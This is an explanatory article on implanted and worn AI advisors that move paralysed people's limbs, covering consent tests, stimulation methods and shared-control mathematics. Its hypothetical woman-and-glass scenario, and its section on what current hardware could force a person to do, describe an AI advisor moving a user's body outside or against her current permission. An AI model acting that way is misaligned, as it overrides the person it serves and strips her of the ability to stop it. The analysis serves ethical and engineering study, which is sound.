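# Unsanctioned control of a person's movements by an implanted AI advisor, and consent in neural implants

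## What an implanted AI advisor is and when its control is unsanctioned

An implanted AI advisor is AI software that works through a device inside a person's body. It interprets the person's situation, recommends actions and, in some designs, can carry them out. The broader term "embedded AI advisor" also covers software that works through worn devices, such as a sleeve of electrodes on the forearm. Engineers develop the underlying devices mainly for people who cannot move or speak because of injury or disease. The devices could help them regain abilities such as holding a cup, writing or phoning a spouse.

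Unsanctioned control is movement that an implanted device produces outside what the user has authorised, or continues after she has withdrawn permission. For example, software that can move her arm at her request can also move it without a request, or keep moving it after she has said stop. The definition depends entirely on permission, so even a harmless movement can be unsanctioned.

### From recording to movement

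Most of these devices follow some or all of the same loop. Electrodes record the electrical activity of the brain or nerves. Software decodes the recording, meaning it estimates the state of the nervous system or the movement the person is attempting. A controller selects an action based on that estimate. In a device for movement, an actuator such as a muscle stimulator, powered glove or robotic arm then carries out the action. The device's sensors and the user's eyes feed back the result, and the loop starts again.

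*Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026), a review of devices that stimulate the nervous system, separates decoding, which estimates a person's state, from deciding how to act on that estimate. A decoder can correctly identify what a person is attempting while the controller selects a different action.

An epilepsy implant already in use in patients shows the loop in a simple form. It monitors electrical activity at the surface of the brain for a pattern that signals a seizure. Roughly a tenth to half a second after the pattern appears, the implant sends brief pulses to the place where the seizure starts, without any instruction from the patient. Lu and Miao cite a median fall in seizures of 82 per cent after three years among 324 patients.

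That makes it a closed-loop device, one that measures the body's state and adjusts its own output. An open-loop stimulator delivers current at settings a clinician chose in advance, whatever the body is doing. Some spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain are also closed-loop. They measure the cord's response to stimulation and correct the strength to keep the dose steady when the patient sits down or stands up. Lu and Miao put the delay in that loop at 50 to 100 milliseconds. Nobody could approve each correction at that speed, so these devices already rely on standing consent, permission the patient gives once for a whole class of actions.

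It matters where in the loop the AI sits. Lu and Miao describe machine learning as increasingly important in decoding, but the deciding step is often much simpler. For the two uses they rate as clinically established, epilepsy and chronic pain, the controller is either a threshold that triggers stimulation or a formula that corrects the output according to the size, accumulation and rate of change of the error. Researchers have used a neural network to tune such a formula for Parkinson's disease, but in a computer model. An AI advisor would bring far more flexible software into the deciding step, with information about the room as well as the nervous system. It is much harder to specify in advance everything such software might do.

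### Why a recording implant cannot move its user

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. By itself, it picks up voltages through its electrodes but sends no current into the tissue that could make a muscle contract. In a normal movement, according to an explainer in New Humanist, cells in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans and executes voluntary movement, send signals down the spinal cord to a second set of nerve cells, which relay them to the muscles. If a spinal injury breaks this route, a BCI can pick up the signals above the break and translate them into instructions for a wheelchair, a prosthetic limb or a cursor.

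Neuralink's implant is of this kind. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that it does not restore a participant's underlying movement. A fault in its software could send a cursor anywhere on the screen, but it would not move the user's arm.

That protection disappears once someone connects the recording implant to an actuator on the body. The Chinese implant NEO only records, yet it drives an air-powered glove that lets people with paralysed hands grasp things, according to Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*. A stimulating implant, which delivers current to the brain, spinal cord, nerves or muscles, can also link recording to movement. Lu and Miao list one person with long-standing paralysis who could stand and walk with assistance when a device decoded intended movement from the cortex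 and stimulated the spinal cord to match. They class this as single-case evidence, so it shows that the link is possible but gives little indication of how reliably it would work in others.

Software that advises also differs from software that acts. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reports that Bradford Smith, the first Neuralink participant with ALS (a disease that destroys the nerve cells for voluntary movement), has used xAI's chatbot Grok to help draft his replies to people. This is advice, though the article passes on a worry that it blurs the line between what Smith means to say and what the chatbot proposes. A newer Neuralink prototype carries out tasks. A participant who has lost his speech thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and a Grok agent completes it on his computer without further help, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de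 nouveau à sa femme*, a French article based on the company's own account of October 2026. The agent acts on files and windows and has no access to his muscles.

In *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026) describe a spectrum of devices that act on the body. They range from devices that prompt or nudge users but leave the final decision and the movement to them, to devices that make resistance "difficult or impossible in the moment".

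### The phone and the glass

A hypothetical woman has paralysed arms but can speak. She has a recording implant, a muscle stimulator on one arm and an AI advisor that receives images from a camera. Her phone and a glass of water are side by side on the table.

She tries to reach for the phone. The implant records the attempt, and the decoder estimates a forward reach, which fits either object about equally well. The advisor's software combines this estimate with the camera image and a record of her habits. She usually drinks at this hour, so the software rates the glass as the more probable target. The stimulator contracts her arm muscles, and her hand goes to the glass.

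If the advisor had only been able to advise, it would have asked "The glass?" and she would have answered "No, the phone." Asking is clearly safer, but it adds a couple of seconds to every reach, and she might reasonably prefer a device that guesses. Eran Klein, a neurologist quoted in Futurism, describes this trade-off between speed and accuracy in AI-drafted text. A user can delete a wrong guess in text before anyone sees it, but a wrong reach has already happened by the time she can object.

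Her paralysis also limits how she can stop a movement. Mueller and colleagues remark that users who do not trust a device may tighten their muscles, which hinders the computer's control. This gives an able-bodied wearer a crude but real way to resist. This woman cannot tense her arm against the stimulator, so her veto, the signal by which she stops a movement, has to be her voice or something the implant can read.

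### Two tests: scope and currency

The advisor's control was sanctioned when it moved her hand to the glass if she had authorised that kind of movement (the test of scope) and her permission still held (the test of currency). A movement that fails either test is unsanctioned.

If she had told the device to reach only for objects she names aloud, the reach for the glass would be outside the scope of her permission from the start, because she named nothing. If she had instead told it to reach for whatever it judged she most likely wanted, the same reach would be within scope, and choosing the wrong object would be an ordinary error by a device doing what she allowed. If she then said "stop" and the arm went on to lift the glass, that movement would be unsanctioned because her permission was no longer current.

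Both tests have unclear boundaries. She might have phrased her permission by its purpose ("help me get what I want"), in which case every misreading of what she wants would count as a breach. The scope test avoids this by asking about the kind of movement, but someone still has to decide how narrowly to define each kind. Mueller and colleagues give the example of an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, that applies force when its wearer means to lift a child gently, because the software has classified the lift as part of a workout. Whether that force is within scope depends on whether the wearer authorised help with lifting or help with exercise. Under the currency test, some overrun is unavoidable because the microphone needs time to register "stop" and a muscle needs time to relax. A strict reading might fail both an arm that stops a fifth of a second late and one that completes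 the whole reach, even though these are very different failures.

A movement can cause harm and still be sanctioned. Suppose the woman has authorised the device to fetch any cup on the table, and it closes her hand around one that is scalding hot. The movement burns her, but she had permitted the grasp, so if the makers are at fault, as they may well be, it is for poor sensing or design. A movement can also be helpful but unsanctioned. Mueller and colleagues imagine a device that controls a person's walking and slows it when the heart rate rises dangerously. If the user agreed only to help with balance, the slowing is unsanctioned, even if it is good for the heart.

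"Unsanctioned" means only that no permission covered the movement, so the term applies to a rescue as well as an assault. An unsanctioned movement may still be justified, but someone has to give the justification. The objection that this definition is too blunt has some force, because people do accept emergency treatment to which they never consented. But making the definition depend on benefit would be worse, because whether the device needed the user's permission would then depend on its own estimate of what is good for her.

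A device overrides its user when its control prevails over what she is trying to do at that moment. In the story of the glass, the device overrides her under either set of instructions, since she is trying to reach the phone throughout. But she could sanction an override in advance, for instance by asking the device to hold her hand away from a healing wound even when she tries to scratch it. Unsanctioned control can also occur without an override, for instance if the device moves her arm while she is half asleep and not trying to do anything.

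### Four dimensions of control

Mueller and colleagues propose four dimensions for describing what being moved is like and who controls the movement from one second to the next, neither of which permission describes. Control can shift along these dimensions during a single interaction.

Agency is the degree to which the user controls her body or perceives that she does. Actual and perceived control can differ. The woman might feel that she had reached for the glass herself although the advisor chose the movement, or feel that the advisor had moved her when the choice was hers. The feeling of control alone is usually called the sense of agency.

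Directness is whether control is explicit or implicit. Closing her fingers around the glass is explicit control. The advisor could instead control her implicitly by slightly weakening the stimulation whenever her arm moves toward the phone, making the glass easier to reach than the phone.

Initiation concerns who starts a change in control. The user may say "take over", or the software may begin by itself. The Neuralink speech prototype that Tesla Mag describes shows how initiation can shift from the user to the software without drawing attention. The participant used to press a button to start and stop recording his speech, but now the system detects when he is trying to speak. This is a real gain for a man who can barely press buttons, but it also means that recording starts because of the software's inference instead of his deliberate act.

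Control is transparent if the person with the implant can tell that the advisor is moving her body. The advisor can make this clear by saying "moving your arm to the glass"; otherwise, she has to work it out from where her hand goes.

The dimensions do not replace the two tests. An advisor that clearly announces every movement but ignores her shouts to stop is transparent, yet its control is unsanctioned. If she asks it to feed her while she watches television, and doesn't attend to how it does so, she has given up nearly all moment-to-moment control but has sanctioned everything.

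The four dimensions come from a five-day workshop of 24 invited experts, mostly in human-computer interaction, and no experiment has yet shown that they are the right four. The paper's examples are mostly worn devices, such as exoskeletons and skin electrodes, which a user can normally take off. Applying the dimensions to implants is a natural extension, but it probably understates how important it is for the user to be able to object.

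### What exists at the end of 2026

Recording implants are the furthest along. Neuralink reports more than 30 participants, and in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The trial will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices by thought, with a focus on independence in daily life, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The implant remains investigational. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page also lists a study of robotic-arm control and quotes the company's first recipient: "Through Neuralink, I found work." The company selected this testimonial, but the benefit he describes is substantial. In China, NEO has moved from trials to the market, and a patient in Shanghai became the first person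 to receive a commercially approved BCI implant, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026).

Devices that both read and stimulate also exist, but at an earlier stage. The German company Cortec has a stroke patient whose single implant provides stimulation to support motor recovery and lets the patient control a computer by thought. Its chief executive says in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) that, to the company's knowledge, no one had documented this before. Lu and Miao also describe pilot trials in stroke rehabilitation, where software detects an attempted movement in brain signals and triggers muscle stimulation or an exoskeleton. These systems include most of the woman's equipment, but not the advisor. Researchers have also built wearable prototypes in which a language model selects the muscles to stimulate.

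None of the implants above lets AI software interpret a scene, choose a movement and produce it in the user's own arm. The Grok agent comes nearest to making such judgements, but it has no actuator on the body. NEO has an actuator, but its software decodes the user's attempt to grasp and doesn't choose goals. So no implanted advisor has taken over these patients' movements, and Mueller and colleagues describe hacked or misused body-control systems as something that could happen. The full scenario appears in the 2018 film *Upgrade*, in which a chip restores a paralysed man's movement and at first fights for him with his permission, but can act without it after a hacker removes the chip's restrictions.

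## How a device can make a body move

Every voluntary movement ends with motor nerve fibres firing and the muscle fibres attached to them contracting. An electric current can make those nerve fibres fire without a command from the brain. A device can deliver the current to the muscle, nerve, spinal cord or brain. The closer to the brain it acts, the more the movement depends on the person's own nervous system. Gloves and exoskeletons bypass the nervous system and push the limb from outside. Stimulating the brain's reward circuits does not directly move a limb, but it can change what an animal, and perhaps a person, is inclined to do.

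### Muscles and nerves

Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) is the most direct way for a device to move a body. Electrodes on the skin or inside the muscle deliver short pulses of current that make nearby nerve fibres fire, which causes the muscle to contract. Researchers first linked EMS to brain recordings in monkeys, which learned to move their wrists by changing the activity of their motor cortex, according to the review *Historical perspectives, challenges, and future directions of implantable brain-computer interfaces*.

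Ian Burkhart, who had injured his spinal cord at 19, was the first person to move his own paralysed hand through electrodes inside his motor cortex. Surgeons implanted an array of 96 electrodes in the hand area. In 2016 a team from the Battelle Memorial Institute and Ohio State University reported that software could decode which movement he was attempting and send a matching pattern of current through a sleeve of electrodes on his forearm. With this stimulation he made six wrist and hand movements, none of which he could make without it. He could also grasp a bottle, pour out its contents and stir them. When a screen prompted him to make each of the six movements, his hand was in the right position in about 70 per cent of video frames.

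*Dexterous Control of Seven Functional Hand Movements Using Cortically-Controlled Transcutaneous Muscle Stimulation* (Colachis, Bockbrader and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version with seven movements. Every 100 milliseconds, the software reduced the recording to 96 numbers, one per implanted electrode, and gave each movement a score between −1 and 1. If any score rose above zero, the system stimulated the muscles for the movement with the highest score. The sleeve had up to 130 electrodes and delivered 50 pulses a second, each lasting 500 microseconds at up to 20 milliamperes. The researchers had found the electrode pattern for each movement by trial and error and stored it in a database. Burkhart did not confirm the choice before his hand moved, so a misread attempt would still have moved it.

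The team reports more than 95 per cent accuracy for each movement, measured by how often the decoder's output for that movement matched the prompt. But the screen prompted any single movement for only about a sixteenth of a training block, so if the measure covers the whole block, a decoder that never selected the movement would have scored about 94 per cent. The tests with real objects are better evidence. In 30-second trials, Burkhart moved more of each type of object than he could without the system, except for small blocks, and he moved the heaviest objects significantly faster.

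Stimulating a nerve at one point can activate several muscles. Azevedo Coste, William and colleagues (2022), in *Activating effective functional hand movements in individuals with complete tetraplegia*, placed electrodes with several contacts on two arm nerves in two people with paralysis of all four limbs. They could select bundles of fibres within the nerve by changing how the current spread over the contacts, and so produce grasps they describe as powerful. Electrodes implanted in the muscles can also move the elbow and shoulder. *Summary of over Fifty Years with Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a 53-year-old man with two brain arrays and 36 electrodes in his hand, elbow and shoulder muscles, who succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of single-joint movements. He still needed a motorised support to hold his arm up.

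Whether a user can resist depends on which muscles she still controls. Burkhart could have resisted in more ways than the woman with the phone and the glass. He could not have forced his fingers open against a stimulated grip, but he could have pulled his whole arm away, because he had full movement in his shoulders and could bend his elbows.

### How much current it takes

Whether a pulse moves anything depends on both its strength and its length. A nerve fibre fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. A short pulse has less time to bring this about, so it needs more current. *Evaluation of Peripheral Electrostimulation Thresholds in Human Model* gives the standard strength-duration relation:

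I_threshold = I_rheobase × (1 + chronaxie / pulse width)

The rheobase is the smallest current that activates the fibre when the pulse is very long. The chronaxie is the pulse width at which the threshold current is twice the rheobase.

Suppose a nerve in the forearm has a rheobase of 5 milliamperes and a chronaxie of 200 microseconds (round numbers for illustration). At Burkhart's pulse width of 500 microseconds, the threshold is 5 × (1 + 200/500) = 7 milliamperes, within the 20 milliamperes his stimulator could deliver. At 100 microseconds, it rises to 5 × (1 + 200/100) = 15 milliamperes. At 50 microseconds, it is 25 milliamperes, so the stimulator could not produce the movement.

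The threshold is sensitive to the chronaxie, which varies between tissues. *Extracellular Neural Microstimulation May Activate Much Larger Regions than Expected by Simulations* reports a measured average of about 900 microseconds in three motoneurons, the nerve cells that drive muscle. With that value, the threshold at 500 microseconds would be 14 milliamperes instead of 7. This variation is one reason a setting that works for one person or electrode position may do nothing for another.

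*A Comprehensive Survey of Electrical Stimulation Haptic Feedback in Human-Computer Interaction* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that deeper nerves are harder to activate and that placing electrodes further apart sends the current deeper. Thick fibres are easier to activate than thin ones, especially with short pulses. Pain fibres are mostly thin, so short pulses can activate other fibres with less pain. In someone who still has feeling in the limb, pain probably limits how hard a device can drive a muscle through the skin, and a well-chosen pulse would raise that limit.

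### Why stimulated muscle tires and fine movement is hard

An engineer can use the strength-duration relation to predict when a fibre will fire, but not to work out how to produce a steady pull of the right strength. In voluntary effort, the brain varies which motor units are active. A motor unit is one motoneuron and the muscle fibres it drives. Units take turns and fire at different moments, so the muscle pulls smoothly while some of its fibres rest.

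Stimulation removes this turn-taking. According to the review *Physiological Basis of Skeletal Muscle Electrical Stimulation in Heart Failure*, it activates the same motor units in every contraction, all at once and regardless of type. The fibres near the electrode therefore get no rest. Because they all twitch at once, the stimulator also has to pulse faster to merge the twitches into a steady contraction, according to *Functional electrical stimulation and brain-machine interfaces for simultaneous control*. In that paper's experiments on wrist and finger movement, some muscles tired significantly after as little as three minutes.

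The two papers disagree about part of the reason a stimulated grip weakens much sooner than a voluntary one. The wrist and finger study repeats a common explanation, which it calls "reverse recruitment", that stimulation recruits the large, quickly tiring motor units before the small, durable ones or together with them. The review concludes that the evidence does not support a true reversal and that recruitment is non-selective. The difference matters to engineers trying to fix the problem.

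Fine movement is hard for a related reason. *Closed-loop functional optogenetic stimulation* compared electrical stimulation with a technique, not yet in clinical use, that uses light to activate genetically modified nerve cells. To move a joint through 30 degrees, the electrical system used only the range from about 60 to 100 per cent of its maximum current, while the light system used 20 to 100 per cent. With electricity, a small change in current therefore makes a large change in position. Large electrodes add to the difficulty. Those in Burkhart's sleeve were 12 millimetres across and sat 15 to 22 millimetres apart, over a forearm packed with small muscles. He got a set of calibrated grips, which require much less finger control than playing a piano.

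### The spinal cord

Most spinal injuries spare the nerve cells in the lower cord that produce walking but cut off the brain's commands to them. Lorach, Galvez and colleagues (2023), in *Walking naturally after spinal cord injury using a brain–spine interface*, built a digital link between one man's brain and his lower spinal cord. He was 38 and had lived with a partial spinal cord injury in his neck for ten years. Surgeons replaced two discs of his skull with recording implants, each with 64 electrodes that rested on the membrane around the brain. A strip of 16 electrodes from an earlier trial already lay over his lower spinal cord.

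The current enters where sensory nerves join the spinal cord, not at the leg muscles, and excites the groups of motoneurons that bend or straighten a particular joint. Bending the left hip, for example, took 40 pulses a second of 14 to 16 milliamperes. The software first estimated which joint the man was trying to move, then how far and in which direction, and sent updated commands to the stimulator every 300 milliseconds.

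Within two minutes of calibration, he could control his hip muscles with 97 per cent accuracy while lying down. When the researchers expanded the system to six joints plus rest, accuracy fell to 74 per cent, compared with 14 per cent by chance, and the decoder lagged by about 1.1 seconds. He walked with crutches, climbed stairs and crossed uneven ground. When the researchers switched the link off during these early sessions, he immediately became unable to step, although the implants still detected his attempts.

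An earlier trial that used preset stimulation to support his training had already enabled him to step with a wheeled walker. That system used motion sensors to estimate when he meant to step, and he reported that the timing was often wrong. The brain link improved on this mainly by matching the stimulation to his intention. It may also have helped his nerves recover, since after 40 training sessions he could walk ten metres on crutches with the stimulation off. Lorach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the link would work for more severe injuries or injuries elsewhere in the spinal cord.

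People have also moved under stimulation without a brain link. *Expanding Indications for Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation in Spinal Cord Injury* describes a 2022 study in which preset patterns enabled three people with complete sensory and motor paralysis to stand, walk and cycle within a day. *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery* reviews research on the newest systems, in which stimulation below the injury restored voluntary leg movement and stimulation above it gave participants a sense of where their legs were. Deep-learning software helped tailor the settings to each person.

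Stimulating the spinal cord can produce movement without any intention to move. In *Closed-loop control of spinal cord stimulation to restore hand function after paralysis*, Zimmermann and Jackson (2014) describe earlier experiments in which stimulating the neck region of the cord made anaesthetised monkeys reach and grasp. In their own experiment, the monkeys were awake with one hand temporarily paralysed, and signals from their cortex controlled the stimulation, which let them grasp and pull a handle again.

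A conscious user with a partial injury can resist to some extent, because his surviving nerve pathways act on the same motoneurons as the stimulator. He can add to its effect and presumably oppose it. The man in Lausanne could also set the maximum strength of stimulation on a touch screen. But if he had to stop a step through the decoder, a lag like the one in the six-joint test would be long enough for his foot to land.

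### The motor cortex

A device can also start a movement at the top of the normal pathway by stimulating the motor cortex. Researchers usually do this from outside the head with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic coil induces a current in the brain. *Effect of coil orientation on strength–duration time constant and I-wave activation* describes the strength-duration curve for this method, which relates the duration of a pulse to the strength needed to produce a muscle response.

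A single pulse typically produces a brief twitch. It ends before the person can react, so she cannot resist it, but she can correct her position afterwards. According to Lu and Miao, magnetic stimulation is precise to the scale of centimetres. Implanted microelectrodes can stimulate at a much finer scale, but none of the human systems above uses them to produce useful movement.

This route needs a working connection from the cortex to the muscles, which limits its use in the people most likely to have implants. If a spinal injury paralysed the woman's arms, a signal that a device started in her motor cortex would stop at the injury, just as her own commands do.

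### Gloves and exoskeletons

A powered glove moves the fingers from outside, so it needs no working nerve or muscle. On 13 March 2026, China's regulator approved one such system, Neuracle's NEO, for people who cannot grasp because of neck injuries. Users must be between 18 and 60 and, according to BrainFacts (2026), must still have some movement in their upper arms. Reuters described the electrodes as going directly into the brain, but Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports that they do not touch brain tissue, which fits Reuters's own statement that they sit outside the brain's outer membrane.

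Fudan University, whose Huashan Hospital led the trial, says that hand grasping improved in all 32 patients. Its announcement, *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026), does not mention a comparison group, so the effect of the implant is hard to separate from that of the training. One patient, a 40-year-old man called Dong, trained for at least six hours a day. A month after his operation in November 2024, he lifted a cup with the glove. He later had the implant removed and could write his name, supporting his right hand with his left. This recovery is striking after four years without progress, but the university says it came "two years later", which cannot be right for an article published in March 2026.

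*Neuromotor prosthetic to treat stroke-related paresis* provides evidence from one stroke patient that the device itself helps. A powered brace opened and closed the patient's hand in response to signals from four arrays in the motor cortex. The patient scored 10 points on a standard arm test with the brain-controlled brace, 5 when muscle signals controlled it and none without a device. Larger trials of brain-triggered muscle stimulation and exoskeletons after stroke show a more modest benefit. Lu and Miao cite an average advantage of 3.26 points on a 66-point scale of arm function.

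A glove doesn't tire as stimulated muscle does, and its strength depends on the air pressure or motor its designers choose. NEO's users could not resist the glove with their paralysed fingers, but most could probably pull the arm back. Anyone nearby could also take the glove off, which is a considerable advantage over an implanted stimulator. A leg exoskeleton can in principle be taken off too, although its wearer may need help to get out of it and could fall if it stopped suddenly.

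### Reward, mood and impulse

The routes above produce a particular movement. A device could instead influence what its user wants to do and leave the movement to her. The clearest demonstration is *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (Talwar, Xu and Hawley, 2002), which showed that an experimenter could guide a freely moving rat from a distance by stimulating its brain.

Science News' *Rescue Rat* describes how researchers fitted five rats with electrodes and electronic backpacks. Pulses to the brain areas that process whisker signals presumably felt like a touch on the left or right side of the face. When a rat turned towards the touch, the operator stimulated its medial forebrain bundle, part of the brain's reward circuitry. The rats learned the basic rule within ten minutes, and after a week of training they turned on cue without a reward. Further reward pulses kept them moving forward.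 Operators up to 500 metres away steered them over rubble, up a tree and across brightly lit spaces that rats normally avoid.

Each rat chose its own steps and kept its own balance, and no electrode activated a leg muscle. This is why the animals moved so well over difficult ground, and also why control was incomplete. According to Innovations Report's *Remote-Controlled Rats*, even continuous reward stimulation could not make a rat jump from a dangerous height. Talwar told the outlet that the rats "work with their instincts". They followed the cues because they had learned to, and fear could outweigh the reward.

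Nobody has controlled a person's movements this way. The nearest human evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver current deep in the brain, most often to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Some patients become disinhibited, acting on impulses they would previously have held back. In *Deep Brain Stimulation for Consciousness Disorders*, Deli and Green (2024) link this to changes in circuits that use dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. They say disinhibition is one reason clinics screen patients psychologically before surgery and monitor them afterwards.

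Ethicists have written extensively about patients whose personality seemed to change under DBS, but how common such changes are is disputed. Deli and Green cite a critical review which found that this literature gives the changes far more prominence than their likelihood or nature justifies. They add that similar changes can follow treatment for brain tumours, and that this risk does not justify discouraging treatment that can save a patient's life or abilities. Their argument shows that vivid cases are a poor guide to how often the changes occur, but they give no rate of their own. In Parkinson's disease, it is also hard to tell whether DBS caused a change, because drugs that act on dopamine can themselves cause compulsive behaviour such as gambling and overspending.

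Even if disinhibition is rare, it would matter if an AI advisor could adjust the stimulation. But it is a very blunt means of control, because it may make a person more likely to act on whatever impulse she has, without selecting the impulse. Software could also affect mood. Lu and Miao describe a single patient with severe depression whose implant detected a pattern of brain activity specific to her and responded with stimulation. The treatment brought rapid and lasting relief but did not direct her towards any particular act.

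When stimulation moves a person's arm, she can try to pull it back because she still wants something else. If the stimulation instead changes what she wants, she may see nothing to resist.

### What present hardware could force a person to do

If a paralysed person already has the right implant or sleeve, software could close their hand around an object, open it again, or bend their wrist or elbow. It could also move the legs of some people with spinal injuries in a stepping motion. Clinicians have already calibrated the electrodes and stored the settings for each movement, so the software would not have to work them out.

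An implanted AI advisor could not make someone walk across a city against her will. People who walk with spinal stimulation use crutches or a frame and do most of the balancing themselves. A user who refused to cooperate could let go of the support, though she would probably fall. Today's stimulators control the hand too coarsely to make it forge a signature, and they tire the muscles too quickly to keep up a strong grip for long. A motorised glove could hold on for longer, until someone removed it. Brain stimulation could make some actions more or less likely, but no system used in humans can implant a specific plan this way.

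Deli and Green raise the possibility that someone could use deep brain stimulation to impose control over a person's arousal and awareness. Researchers have already altered the depth of people's sleep by stimulating the brainstem. Such a device might be able to stop a person from acting but not to make her do anything in particular.

A device generally needs less control over a user's body to harm her than to help her. To lift a cup of hot tea to her mouth, it must produce an accurate reach, a steady grip and a smooth movement of the whole arm, which present systems manage only partly and with support. It can spill the tea over her lap with one badly timed pulse to the muscles that open her hand.

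## How shared control mixes the user's command with the machine's

In shared control, a movement results from both the user's command and the machine's. Engineers use it because brain signals are noisy, which causes decoders to make mistakes. If a decoder has to estimate every moment of a movement, its errors accumulate.

The problem is worst for electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Hart (2025) explains in *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* that surgically implanted systems read the brain effectively, but their cost and risks have kept them from wide use. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), a study by the Tokyo company Araya, EEG software correctly distinguished between two imagined movements 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

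Designers can compensate for a weak signal with other information. Sangjoon Lee helped build an AI copilot, which is software that infers what the user wants and helps carry it out. Lee told Hart that the copilot combines the decoder's output with sources such as a video feed of the robotic arm and the user's recent control. The woman with the phone and the glass has an advisor that does much the same with its camera and its record of her habits. It first infers her goal, then combines her command with its own.

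### Inferring the goal

The usual tool for goal inference is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | signals) ∝ P(signals | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal), called the prior, is how probable the goal was before she tried to move. P(signals | goal) is how probable the recorded signals would be if she had that goal. The software multiplies the two for each goal and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the record of her habits gives the glass a prior of 0.8 and the phone 0.2. This time the decoder can partly distinguish the two reaches, and her signals are three times as probable if she wants the phone as if she wants the glass. The phone scores 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the glass 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the probability that she wants the phone is 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43, and her hand goes to the glass. Her hand would go to the phone only if her signals favoured it by more than four to one.

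If the record of her habits is accurate, the glass is the more likely target on this evidence. The drawback appears over many reaches. Suppose a device that followed the decoder alone would choose the right object 75 per cent of the time. A device that also used the prior would be right 80 per cent of the time, but she could no longer reach her phone at all. The device would choose the glass every time, because a signal for the phone would never be strong enough to outweigh the prior.

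That is an extreme case, with one reading per reach and a habit that outweighs the decoder. The advisor could wait for a second reading. If that reading were independent and also favoured the phone three to one, the phone would score 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 against 0.8, and its probability would rise to 0.69. But two readings taken moments apart share some of their noise, so the gain would be smaller, and she would have to wait longer for every reach. Whatever the design, a prior based on habit makes the device least reliable when she wants something unusual.

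### Blending the two commands

Once the software has chosen a goal, it can work out its own command for getting there and mix it with hers:

command = (1 − a) × user + a × machine

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share of control. At 0 the arm follows the user's decoded command, and at 1 her command has no effect. The decoded command is an estimate of what she wants, so even at 0 the arm will sometimes do something she did not intend.

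Suppose her hand is midway between the phone on the right and the glass on the left. The decoder estimates that she is trying to move right at 10 centimetres a second, and the advisor's command is to move left at the same speed. When a is 0.25, the hand moves right at 5 centimetres a second. At 0.5 it stops, and she might well think the device has broken. At 0.75 it moves left at 5 centimetres a second. Any value above 0.5 meets the definition of an override.

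That turning point applies only when the two commands are equally strong. If the decoder turns her weak signal into only 5 centimetres a second, the arm moves the advisor's way as soon as a exceeds one third. So at the same setting, someone with a poor signal may lose control of the arm while someone with a strong signal keeps it. If the two commands are at right angles, the blend sends the hand into the gap between the objects, where neither command was aimed.

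### How much authority to give the machine

If a is fixed, she can learn what to expect from the machine, but it pushes just as hard when its confidence is low as when it is very high. The alternative is to let a rise with the machine's confidence, and the result depends heavily on the rule that links the two.

In the example, the advisor gives the glass a probability of 0.57. With equal and opposite commands, a rule that set a equal to that probability would make her hand drift left, towards the glass, at 1.4 centimetres a second. A more cautious rule might set a equal to the difference between the two probabilities, 0.14. With the same commands, signals and prior, her hand would then move right, towards the phone, at about 7 centimetres a second.

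The software's own actions can also raise its confidence. If it uses the position of her hand as evidence of her goal, its push towards the glass makes the glass seem a more probable goal, which raises a and strengthens the push. To avoid this, it would have to separate her contribution to the movement from its own.

Some designs change the machine's level of authority in steps. *NeuroCommitSSM* (2026) describes a system that combines EEG, muscle signals and eye tracking, with data from 32 adults in a laboratory. The software computes a readiness score between 0 and 1, and a filter keeps brief fluctuations from triggering anything. A supervising program then checks whether the robot can perform the action and makes it hold still, assist or commit to the action.

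Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposes that the level of help should depend not only on the system's confidence but also on the stakes, how tired the user is and what goals she or her clinician has set. The system would act quickly when her intent is clear and little can go wrong. Under moderate uncertainty it might offer ranked alternatives, and when the stakes are high it would ask for confirmation or hand back control. Under this scheme, an advisor that was 57 per cent sure would probably show her both options, and if the glass held scalding tea it would have to ask. Nobody has yet tested this design framework as a whole, and Nagarajan accepts that some users may prefer speed to fine control.

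The right amount of help also varies with the task. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people with paralysis of all four limbs used muscle signals to control a mobile robot at home. Shared control saved them the most time when the robot had to cross several rooms and line up with distant objects. When they had a close view of the task, steering the robot themselves was sometimes just as fast. By the last day of the study, they completed a task with a cup faster under shared control and rated it more usable, with a similar workload. Because the study tested the system's intended users in their own homes, it is better evidence of practical benefit than most laboratory studies.

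### The UCLA copilot

*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), by Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes the best-known test of an AI copilot with a brain-computer interface. The participants were three healthy people and one man with paraplegia (paralysis of the legs). All four used EEG electrodes on the scalp, not an implant, to control a cursor and a robotic arm rather than their own limbs.

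Participants trained the decoder by repeating a prompted action for 20 seconds at a time. The team tried having paralysed participants attempt to move the left leg, the right leg or both legs. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a neural network extracted features from the EEG and passed them to a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The system kept adjusting the decoder during use.

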